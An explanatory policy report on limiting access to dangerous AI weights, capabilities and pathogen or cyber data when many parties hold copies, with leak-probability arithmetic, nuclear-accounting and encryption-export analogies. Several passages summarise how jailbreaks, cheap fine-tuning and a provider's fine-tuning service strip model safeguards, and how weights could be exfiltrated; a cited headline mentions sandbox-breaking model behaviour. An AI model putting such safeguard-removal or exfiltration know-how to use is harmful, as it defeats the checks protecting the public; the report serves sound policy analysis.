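# Restricting access to dangerous AI capabilities and data when many parties hold copies

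## What is being restricted, and who holds it

Access restriction in artificial intelligence means limiting who can use a model or dataset that could help someone do serious harm. Discussion mostly concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some models and biological datasets can partly replace the expertise needed to make biological weapons. Because models and datasets are files, companies, governments, universities and individuals may each have a copy, and a rule that binds one holder does not restrict the others.

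Governments and companies can restrict access in several ways. A protected zone is a controlled computing environment where people can work with a model or dataset but cannot copy it out. Tiered access gives users different capabilities or data depending on the risk and on how thoroughly the provider has vetted their identity, affiliation and purpose. Export controls require government permission to send goods or technology abroad or to give them to foreigners. Which of these makes sense depends on what someone wants to restrict and from whom.

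### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A language model predicts the next piece of text by converting its input into numbers and combining them with billions of other numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware. A file of 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 140 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a portable drive.

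Most users have hosted access, meaning they use a model through an app or a programming interface while it runs on its provider's computers, without receiving its weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as downloads open only to registered users, but the most important distinction is whether the weights leave the provider's control. In this report, a holder is any party with its own copy of the weights or of a dataset, so someone who only subscribes to a chatbot is not a holder.

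Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests or that block its answers to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards on GPT-6 Astra: training the model to refuse, classifiers (programs that score requests or answers for danger), and later detection and disruption of abuse. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other layers to catch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block a request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

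Trained refusals are part of a model's weights and are copied along with them, while classifiers and logs stay on the provider's computers.

Someone with only hosted access to a model can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model many questions, collecting the answers and training a second model on them. A provider can therefore lose exclusive control of some of a model's abilities even if it guards the weights perfectly. OpenAI has reported groups trying to distill its models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.

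### Weights, capabilities and data

A restriction can apply to possessing a model's weights, using a capability, or possessing the data from which a model learns that capability. People often don't distinguish between these, and a measure that restricts one may not restrict the others.

Keeping the weights from others is mainly a matter of computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats it separately from the controls on ordinary use. One aim is to limit the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's consent. Developers are willing to accept delays for this kind of protection. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, partly to better protect model weights (HuffPost Greece,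 *Anthropic*).

A developer can give some users more access to a capability than others without giving any of them the weights. The clearest example is in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. Those that pass vetting may make requests that Fable's safeguards would block.

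Restrictions on data apply before the model exists. Hazardous data is data that would help a person, or a model trained on it, to cause serious harm. One reason to restrict it is that removing a capability from a finished model is hard. Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous capability altogether would be ideal, but that the technique has remained elusive and may also damage useful abilities. Keeping the data out of training looks better by comparison, at least where a capability depends on a few identifiable datasets. That is plausible for some pathogen data but probably much less so for hacking, because a model that has learned to write good software has already learned much of what it needs to break it.

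Access to one of these can give access to another. Anyone with the weights and the hardware to run them can use the capability. Anyone who can use it may be able to distill it, and anyone with the data, enough computing power and enough skill can try to train their own model. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, add that knowing how a developer trained a model, how big it is and what it can do makes it easier for someone else to build a similar one, even without any of the files.

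### Who holds copies

The developer always holds a copy, and access within the company is spread across the staff and systems that develop the model. They need to work with checkpoints, the many versions of the weights saved during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra lists encryption of checkpoints and stricter isolation among the steps the company took to secure its internal work.

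Cloud companies may also hold copies. Customers can get Fable 5.2 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Each cloud company may store the weights on its own machines or only pass requests to machines the developer controls, and customers may not be able to tell which. If a cloud company stores the weights, their security also depends on that company's staff and defences.

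The same distinction applies to business partners. A security firm that uses a restricted model through an account has hosted access but does not hold a copy. If the firm runs the model in its own data centre, perhaps because its clients' code is not allowed to leave the building, it is a holder.

Three outside organisations tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release: the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design. Testers don't need a copy of a model, but thorough testing requires more than a chat interface. Anderljung and colleagues argue that outside examiners need, among other things, access to the base model (roughly, the model before the developer turns it into a product) and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). They also warn that wider access makes a leak or theft more likely, and that neither can be reversed. As a compromise,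 they suggest letting examiners work remotely through cloud interfaces.

For an open-weight model, the list of holders is open-ended, because anyone can download the file and upload it elsewhere, whole or altered. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that public repositories host millions of models, a substantial share of them modified versions of a comparatively small number of originals. If the developer deletes its own page, the copies on other sites remain.

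Datasets spread in much the same way. A dataset usually starts in a repository, and other repositories may mirror it. GenBank, the American public archive of genetic sequences, exchanges records daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan. Laboratories download what they need and may keep it long after a project ends. A developer that has trained a model on the data has probably kept a copy too. If a repository starts asking users to register, it controls only the downloads made after that.

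### What a host can do that a supplier of files cannot

Toh and Jain list the powers a developer has over a model it hosts, and argue that it loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Events in 2026 provide an example of each of the main powers.

- The host can log. Customers of Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted, so there is a record to go back to if something looks wrong. A downloaded model runs on the holder's own machine, and the developer gets no record at all.
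- It can limit, by capping the number of requests or by narrowing what a particular account may ask. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests. The holder of a copy sets its own limits, and hardware is the only cap on how much it runs.
- It can revoke. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Had they been running a copy, there would have been no account to close, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed them.
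- It can update the safeguards, in either direction. Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% in August because too many were harmless, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported. It could have tightened them just as quickly for every user. A holder can ignore an update.
- It can withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government directive on export control, according to the archive page Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. A directive like that, addressed to the developer of an open-weight model, would stop new downloads from the developer's site and leave the existing copies running.

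The holder of a copy can also try to remove its safeguards. In experiments that Toh and Jain review, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 worth of computing, and Yang and colleagues stripped a model's safety training with only about a hundred examples. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers today may build safeguards that are harder to remove, so Toh and Jain want any open-weight release to be tested for whether its safeguards survive deliberate retraining. Retraining also limits what a developer's evaluations cover, because the developer tests the version it publishes and people downstream run modified versions that nobody has tested.

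A hosted model's protections can still be removed. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, Zhan and colleagues did this to a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its provider offered to customers. A provider can, however, detect such an attempt and shut it off. Like all of a host's powers, this depends on the host noticing misuse and choosing to act.

Publishing weights also has benefits. It lets people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research and check a developer's claims. Toh and Jain want less capable models to stay open for these reasons. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act. The case for restricting weights therefore depends heavily on which models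 count as dangerous.

### How developers decide that a capability is dangerous

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves what to restrict. Shah and colleagues describe the usual method. The developer works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, picks tasks that represent the abilities this would take, sets a score at which misuse becomes plausible, and tests the model on the tasks. The developer can argue that a model scoring below this threshold needs no special protection, and applies stricter safeguards to one scoring above it. Anthropic calls this logic "if-then".

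OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and in reports on its models it calls the policy's two levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

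| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice | put safeguards in place before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | put safeguards in place during development, and halt development until it has specified them |
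| Anthropic, CB-1 | significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with catastrophic potential | run classifiers, exempt trusted users from them, and secure the weights against theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | replace the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would need to develop and deploy a new weapon, with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats |

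OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it designated Astra Critical, the first time it had used that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it assembled 20 serious ones that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

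OpenAI ran its benchmark tests with looser safeguards than ordinary users get. That is the right way to measure a capability, but it means the Critical rating describes the model rather than what the public can do with it. In November, *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws. OpenAI also rated this model Critical and released it at first to a small group of verified clients.

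Anthropic judges that its models have not reached CB-2, the higher biology threshold. In September it placed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, and in November it decided that the 5.2 versions also fell short of CB-2. The evidence included an exercise in which teams worked on research problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

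That complaint seems fair, and it has more force because Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. The older wording concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer one requires that the model could do the work of a world-leading specialist from start to finish, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be one, but a model that greatly helps an expert team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist now falls below CB-2, and it isn't obvious that it would have before. OpenAI also wrote its own rule and judged its own compliance. It held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then concluded that its safeguards were sufficient.

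## How information differs from physical goods

Governments have long restricted dangerous physical goods, such as enriched uranium and pathogen cultures, and proposals for AI often borrow from that experience. For example, Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that AI will probably need an international institution with a role similar to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Some of these controls carry over to models and datasets, but many don't, because a file can be in many places at once.

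### Rival and excludable goods

Economists call a good rival if one party's use of it takes it away from another. For example, a kilogram of uranium in one reactor is not available to another. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, for instance with a lock or a password. A good can have either property, both or neither, which gives four combinations.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
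|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | enriched uranium; a pathogen sample in a locked freezer | fish in the open sea |
| **Not rival** | hosted access to a model; weights that only the developer holds | a published genome; open weights |

The table simplifies a little. A pathogen sample is less rival than uranium, because a laboratory can grow more from a small part of it. Hosted access is partly rival, because the provider's machines can answer only a limited number of requests at once, although the provider can buy more machines.

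If a thief publishes model weights that only the developer held, no one can ever again keep others from using them. With stolen uranium, the police can restore control by finding it and locking it up again.

### The argument from copying

The case against treating files like uranium runs as follows.

1. Physical control works because the material is scarce, because a loss shows up in the accounts, and because the authorities can recover or destroy what a thief has taken.
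2. Anyone who holds a file can copy it at almost no cost, so it does not stay scarce.
3. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the accounts show no loss.
4. Someone who returns or deletes a file cannot prove that no other copy exists, so the authorities can never be sure they have recovered it.
5. Therefore the methods that control physical materials do not control a file once a copy is outside its owner's hands.

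The claims about files are hard to dispute. The claim about physical materials is somewhat idealised, as nuclear accounting shows. People also sometimes overstate the conclusion. An owner can still guard a file before the first copy escapes, and a government can still restrict other things the file's user needs, such as computers or laboratory supplies.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

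The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. To judge how large a loss matters, it defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for unavoidable processing losses. This amount is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it is measured by the content of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

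Operators check for losses by striking a material balance. An operator measures everything physically present in an area of the plant, records what enters and leaves over a period, and then measures everything again. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between what the books show and what is there:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. The book inventory is then 210 kg. If the operator finds 209.2 kg, the MUF is 0.8 kg, a tenth of a significant quantity.

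The meaning of that figure depends on the plant. In a store of countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate if it isn't. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some discrepancy, because measurements are imprecise and bulk processing never balances exactly. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with its statistical uncertainty. A gap of 0.8 kg is unremarkable if the uncertainty is 0.5 kg, but if the uncertainty is 0.1 kg, somebody has probably made a mistake or taken some plutonium.

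This method has weaknesses. A plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of about 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. A thief could take a little at a time and stay within that margin. The IAEA also lists ways a state might deceive inspectors, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another site for the inspection. But a state only needs to borrow material because the same plutonium can't be in two places, so inspectors who visited both sites at once would find one of them short.

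Inspectors may also have some time to act. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into a weapon component takes 7 to 10 days, or one to three months if the plutonium is still in used reactor fuel. It uses these estimates to decide how quickly it needs to detect a diversion.

None of this works for model weights. A model with 2 trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, is a 2-terabyte file. The developer still has the file at the end of the period even if somebody has copied it, so the MUF is zero either way. The significant quantity is a single copy, and a thief who already has suitable hardware can start using it as soon as the transfer finishes.

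A developer can watch the traffic leaving its network instead. Sending 2 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours, which is long enough to notice. But this only helps if the developer is monitoring the right connection during the theft, whereas a nuclear operator can discover a loss months later by weighing what is left.

### The American controls on encryption software

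In the 1990s the United States tried to apply export rules designed for weapons to encryption software, which anyone could copy, and required exporters to get a licence. A State Department official quoted in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explained the controls by saying that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the American government.

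One of the programs at issue was Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which Phil Zimmermann wrote to let ordinary people encrypt their messages. The government opened a criminal investigation of him for publishing encryption software on the internet. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the version of a program that people can read, as a book. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995), a mailing-list post from a mathematician at the University of Bremen, noted that international distributors were selling the book even though its foreword warned that exporting it might not be legal. The mathematician wanted to know whether he could publish the contents online in Germany, or whether anyone could make him destroy his copy.

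From December 1996 the export rules explicitly exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk or CD-ROM. Putting the code on a website that foreigners could reach also counted as an export, unless the publisher took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. The government kept the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so it evidently recognised that scanning could turn print into an electronic copy.

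Activists soon used the exemption to take a printed edition of PGP's source code, 6,000 pages in 12 volumes, to Norway and scan it back into electronic form, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Volunteers proofread the scans, and in August 1997 the code for PGP 5.0 appeared on a website at the University of Oslo. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* noted that the same code had already appeared on a Dutch site, where nobody claimed that the export was legal. The controls had already failed to keep the code in the United States, and the activists scanned the books to have a copy they could plausibly claim was legal.

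As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, for a set of instructions in English and even for his academic paper, although it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in February 1995. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and applicants could not appeal to a court. If officials referred an application to the president, no time limit applied.

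According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the trial judge held that he lacked standing to sue. The case therefore left no appeals ruling in force on whether the government may require a license to publish code.

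PGP is strong evidence that national borders do not stop motivated people from sharing a file. It is weaker evidence that export controls achieved nothing, since American companies sold products with deliberately weakened encryption abroad for years rather than break the law and risk losing business.

Two details of the case also do not transfer easily to AI. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody reads weights that way. Printing was practical only because PGP was small. At 3,000 characters a page, 2 terabytes would fill more than 600 million pages, so a smuggler would use a portable drive instead.

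### Why widely distributed files escape copy protection

The music and film industries had a similar problem, with far more people trying to copy their files. In 2002 four Microsoft researchers, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, argued that copy protection could not stop popular files from spreading. By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people share digital content, from file-sharing networks to copying a disc for a friend. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

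- some users of any widely distributed file will have it in a form that they can copy;
- users will copy a file if they can and if it interests them;
- fast connections link the users to each other.

Once one expert has removed copy protection, everyone else can copy the unprotected version, though most of them couldn't have broken the protection themselves. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere". DVD encryption failed this way. American law made it a crime to develop tools for defeating it, but the code still spread across websites and newsgroups, and people printed it on T-shirts.

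The same reasoning applies to the safeguards of an open-weight model. Only one person has to remove them and upload the result. The safeguards therefore protect the public only if they withstand the most capable person who tries to remove them.

Biddle and colleagues limited their claim to files that thousands or millions of practically anonymous people receive, and they expressly set aside military and industrial secrets. Their argument covers open weights but not weights that stay on one company's servers. It applies only partly to a dataset that a few dozen vetted laboratories hold, since each laboratory can be identified and has something to lose.

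Biddle and colleagues also found that legal action could slow copying. Copyright holders shut down the early websites that offered music files, and then Napster, a file-sharing service that depended on a central index. People could still swap files within circles of friends, but each circle had fewer files to offer. They concluded that even weak protection works well if these circles are isolated from each other, but that almost no protection works if files pass instantly to everyone who wants them.

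A record company can live with some piracy, but if a file could help someone cause a pandemic, one copy in the wrong hands may be enough. Taking such a file off the main download sites would still keep it from people who are merely curious or who give up easily, and some dangerous people are probably among them.

### Information hazards

Weights and datasets are files, but dangerous information can also be short enough to remember. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds, three of which matter for access restrictions.

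A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Learning that something is possible can be enough to make others try it, and Bostrom gives the nuclear bomb as an example. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known facts is especially dangerous, which spares an attacker the search.

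Restricting access to files addresses only data hazards. When a company announces that its model can break into a hardened browser, it tells every competitor and hostile government that such a model is possible, even if the weights stay secure. Restrictions can also create attention hazards, since a public list of restricted pathogen data shows which data experts consider most dangerous. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

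Restriction can also come too late. By 2011 the genomes of smallpox, Ebola, Marburg and the 1918 influenza virus were already public. A rule about new pathogen data can keep future dangerous sequences out of circulation, but not these.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the benefits of information so far outweigh the harms that the best response is to do nothing. Where a response is needed, it may be enough to invest less in discovering or spreading certain kinds of information. He also notes that secrecy has often served special interests, which is a reasonable worry when a company decides which of its models the public may use.

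### Large models need scarce chips

The argument from copying leaves out what a person needs to use the copy. Biddle and colleagues listed playback devices among the things file sharing depends on, and almost everyone had one, because any home computer could play music. A large model needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing in AI. These are rival goods. Gomes quotes Sastry and colleagues, who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

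The weights of the model with 2 trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, so the weights alone require 15 accelerators, and running the model takes further memory for the text it is processing. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the accelerators cost $450,000, excluding servers, networking and power. That is out of reach for most individuals but well within the means of a company, a government or a successful criminal group.

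Compression lowers the bar. Quantisation means storing each parameter less precisely, so that it takes up less space.

| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Accelerators needed for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 4 TB | 29 |
| 1 byte | 2 TB | 15 |
| half a byte | 1 TB | 8 |
| a quarter of a byte | 0.5 TB | 4 |

Quantisation usually makes a model only slightly worse at half a byte per weight, and more noticeably worse below that. Someone who can't afford even four accelerators could keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. If that memory delivers 500 GB a second and the model uses all its weights at each step, the one-byte version takes about four seconds to produce each word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their weights at each step, which shortens the wait. Such speeds might be tolerable for someone with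 a few questions about biology, but they would be a serious handicap in a cyberattack that takes thousands of attempts.

People can also get chips despite the rules. Gomes describes a smuggling network, which the US Department of Justice had broken up by December 2025, that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 accelerators. At $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips. Even if all were H100s, which typically have 80 GB of memory, they could run over 200 copies of the model at one byte per parameter. Renting machines from a cloud company is simpler, but the company may notice.

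Cheaper hardware weakens this barrier slowly. Gomes, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for 15 accelerators to cost what one costs now, and about six years for the eight that the half-byte version needs.

The cost of a given level of ability has fallen much faster. According to the same index, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper hardware would only have halved the cost in that time, so most of the fall probably came from better software and from smaller models that matched the older one. Gomes adds that developers now publish compressed versions of small models that people can run on their own computers, where no cloud company can see them. So the need for chips may keep most people from running a particular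 large model for years, but a smaller model with the same dangerous ability may reach them sooner.

Chips remain a firmer limit on training models than on running them. Gomes points out that the dramatic savings have been in running finished models, while computing power for the most advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. A government that controls chips can therefore expect more success in limiting who builds frontier models than who runs a leaked one.

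### Dangerous knowledge often needs practical skill

Making a pathogen takes more than instructions. Someone has to obtain DNA or a starting culture, keep cells alive, notice when a step has gone wrong and work out why. People learn much of this by working in a laboratory and may find it hard to write down. If the main obstacle is skill rather than information, a leaked file adds less danger than it appears to.

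The public genomes offer some support for this. They have been available for many years, and no known attack has used a virus built from one of them. That may be because the work is difficult, or because very few people have wanted to do it.

AI could weaken this barrier because a model, unlike a published paper, can suggest what to try next when a user describes a failed experiment. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns this kind of help. The low feasibility scores in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 suggest that considerable difficulty remains, but the graders judged written reports, which are weak evidence of how well a novice would do in the lab with a model's help.

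In cybersecurity, the need for practical skill gives much less protection. An attack is software, so a model that can write and test one can do most of the skilled work. GPT-6 Astra built its browser attack in an assessment led by experts, but a user with less expertise could ask for the same result and would need little equipment beyond a computer and access to the model. Once such a model's weights are public, the main physical obstacle left is getting the chips to run it.

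Biology has more of these obstacles because it needs materials and equipment as well as computing. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce the smallpox genome, even though anyone can look up the sequence. This control still works after the data is published because it restricts a physical product, but it covers only people who have to order their DNA. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesis machine does not need a supplier, and Bostrom was already worried in 2011 that these machines were becoming more capable and more widely available.

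## Why risk grows with the number of holders

Nobody can take back a file once it is public, so a file stays restricted only as long as none of its holders leaks it. Each additional holder makes a leak more likely, even if all of them are careful.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that each of n holders has a probability p of leaking a file in a given year, whether through theft, an accident or a dishonest employee. Suppose also that the holders are independent, meaning that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely. Each holder keeps the file safe with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

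P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% a year, the results are:

| Holders | At least one leak within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The 1% is only for illustration. Nobody has a good estimate of the true figure, and it must differ greatly between a large AI company and a small university laboratory.

If the holders have different risks of leaking the file, the chance that none of them leaks it is the product of their individual chances of keeping it safe. Halving the risk at one of the 40 holders, from 1% to 0.5%, lowers the total risk only from 33.1% to 32.8%. If one of the 40 is careless and has a 20% risk, the total rises to 46%. Bringing that holder down to 1% would lower the total slightly more than halving the risk at all 39 others.

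### Weakest-link goods

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied public goods whose total amount depends on whoever contributes least. The secrecy of a shared file works the same way if attackers always find the least secure holder, because only that holder's security then matters. If each holder instead faces separate threats, everyone's security matters and the leak formula applies.

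Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this idea to computer security. In its model, each party weighs the cost of effort against what it would lose if the system failed. Suppose effort x reduces the chance of a leak to e^(−x), and each unit of effort costs 1. A party that would lose v from a leak keeps adding effort until the chance of a leak is 1/v. A company with 100 at stake would accept a 1% risk, while a laboratory with 5 at stake would accept 20%. If only the weakest party's effort counts, the risk for the whole system is 20%. The company has no reason to spend more than the laboratory, because the extra effort wouldn't reduce the risk.

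People contribute too little to most public goods because they can leave the work to others, but Hirshleifer found this problem to be considerably milder for weakest-link goods. In Varian's model, identical parties choose the level of effort that is best for the group, however many of them there are. But when their costs differ, security gets worse as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds security expensive.

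Holders of AI models and pathogen data differ a lot, so the pessimistic result seems more relevant. Varian also counts only the losses of the parties themselves. Most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the laboratory that leaked the data, so even a holder that protected its own interests perfectly would spend too little on security.

Varian's solution is a standard of due care. If the system fails, only a party that fell short of the standard pays for the others' losses. Making one party compensate the others for every failure doesn't work in general, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful, and a weakest-link system needs everyone to be careful.

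### Shared suppliers and common standards

The leak formula is correct only if holders are independent, and they often aren't. They may use the same cloud company or software, so that one breach or flaw exposes many of them.

Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. The second time, they came through an outside cloud provider, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. The Russian business site Инк reported that Uber, Notion and Cursor were among the companies affected. Fireworks confirmed that the intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to 林 (2026), *警惕AI資安風險*. News reports disagree about which incident exposed the weights. Fireworks mainly offers open models, so the breach was probably worse for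 its customers' businesses than for public safety.

If each holder's own risk stays the same, the chance of at least one leak is lower when holders share a source of risk. Suppose that half of each holder's 1% risk comes from a supplier that all 40 use. The file can then leak in 41 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, so the chance of at least one leak is 19% instead of 33%. If the entire risk came from the supplier, the chance would be 1%. Leaks would be rarer, but each would involve all 40 holders. That makes no difference if they all hold the same file, since one leak is enough to expose it, but it is much worse if each holds a different dataset.

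In practice, the risk may change, because a supplier with thousands of customers is an attractive target and may be less careful than the holders would have been on their own. Developers can respond by checking their suppliers. OpenAI dropped the analytics company Mixpanel and promised a wider review of its suppliers after an intruder stole data about OpenAI's customers in November 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* reported. The incident involved no model weights.

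Common security standards reduce p for every holder. If they halve it for all 40, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 33% to 18%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require much stricter standards, because each holder's risk would have to be about 0.13% a year. Cutting the number of holders to five would also bring the chance of a leak to about 5%, with no improvement in security. Some of the protected zones in the next section are a way to do this without turning users away.

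### The unilateralist's curse

A holder may also release a file deliberately because it believes publication would do more good than harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such releases become too likely as the number of holders grows, even if every holder cares only about the common good. Each holder makes its own estimate of a release's value, and any one of them can publish the file whatever the others think. The most optimistic holder therefore decides for everyone, and its estimate is usually too high because it is the highest of many. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

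"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the design of the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to have it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. Independent discovery can therefore increase the number of parties able to release dangerous information.

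In the mathematical model, each holder's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error, and a holder releases the file if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the release would be harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A holder wrongly releases the file if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five holders does so is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. This is the leak formula again, with p as the chance of a misjudgement.

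| True value of the release | One holder | At least one of 5 | At least one of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 99.9% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 60% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |

The curse is weaker for releases that are obviously terrible, because few holders would misjudge them. It is strongest when the harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. Even a disastrous release can meet that condition, because experts may be very uncertain about how much a dangerous model or dataset would help an attacker.

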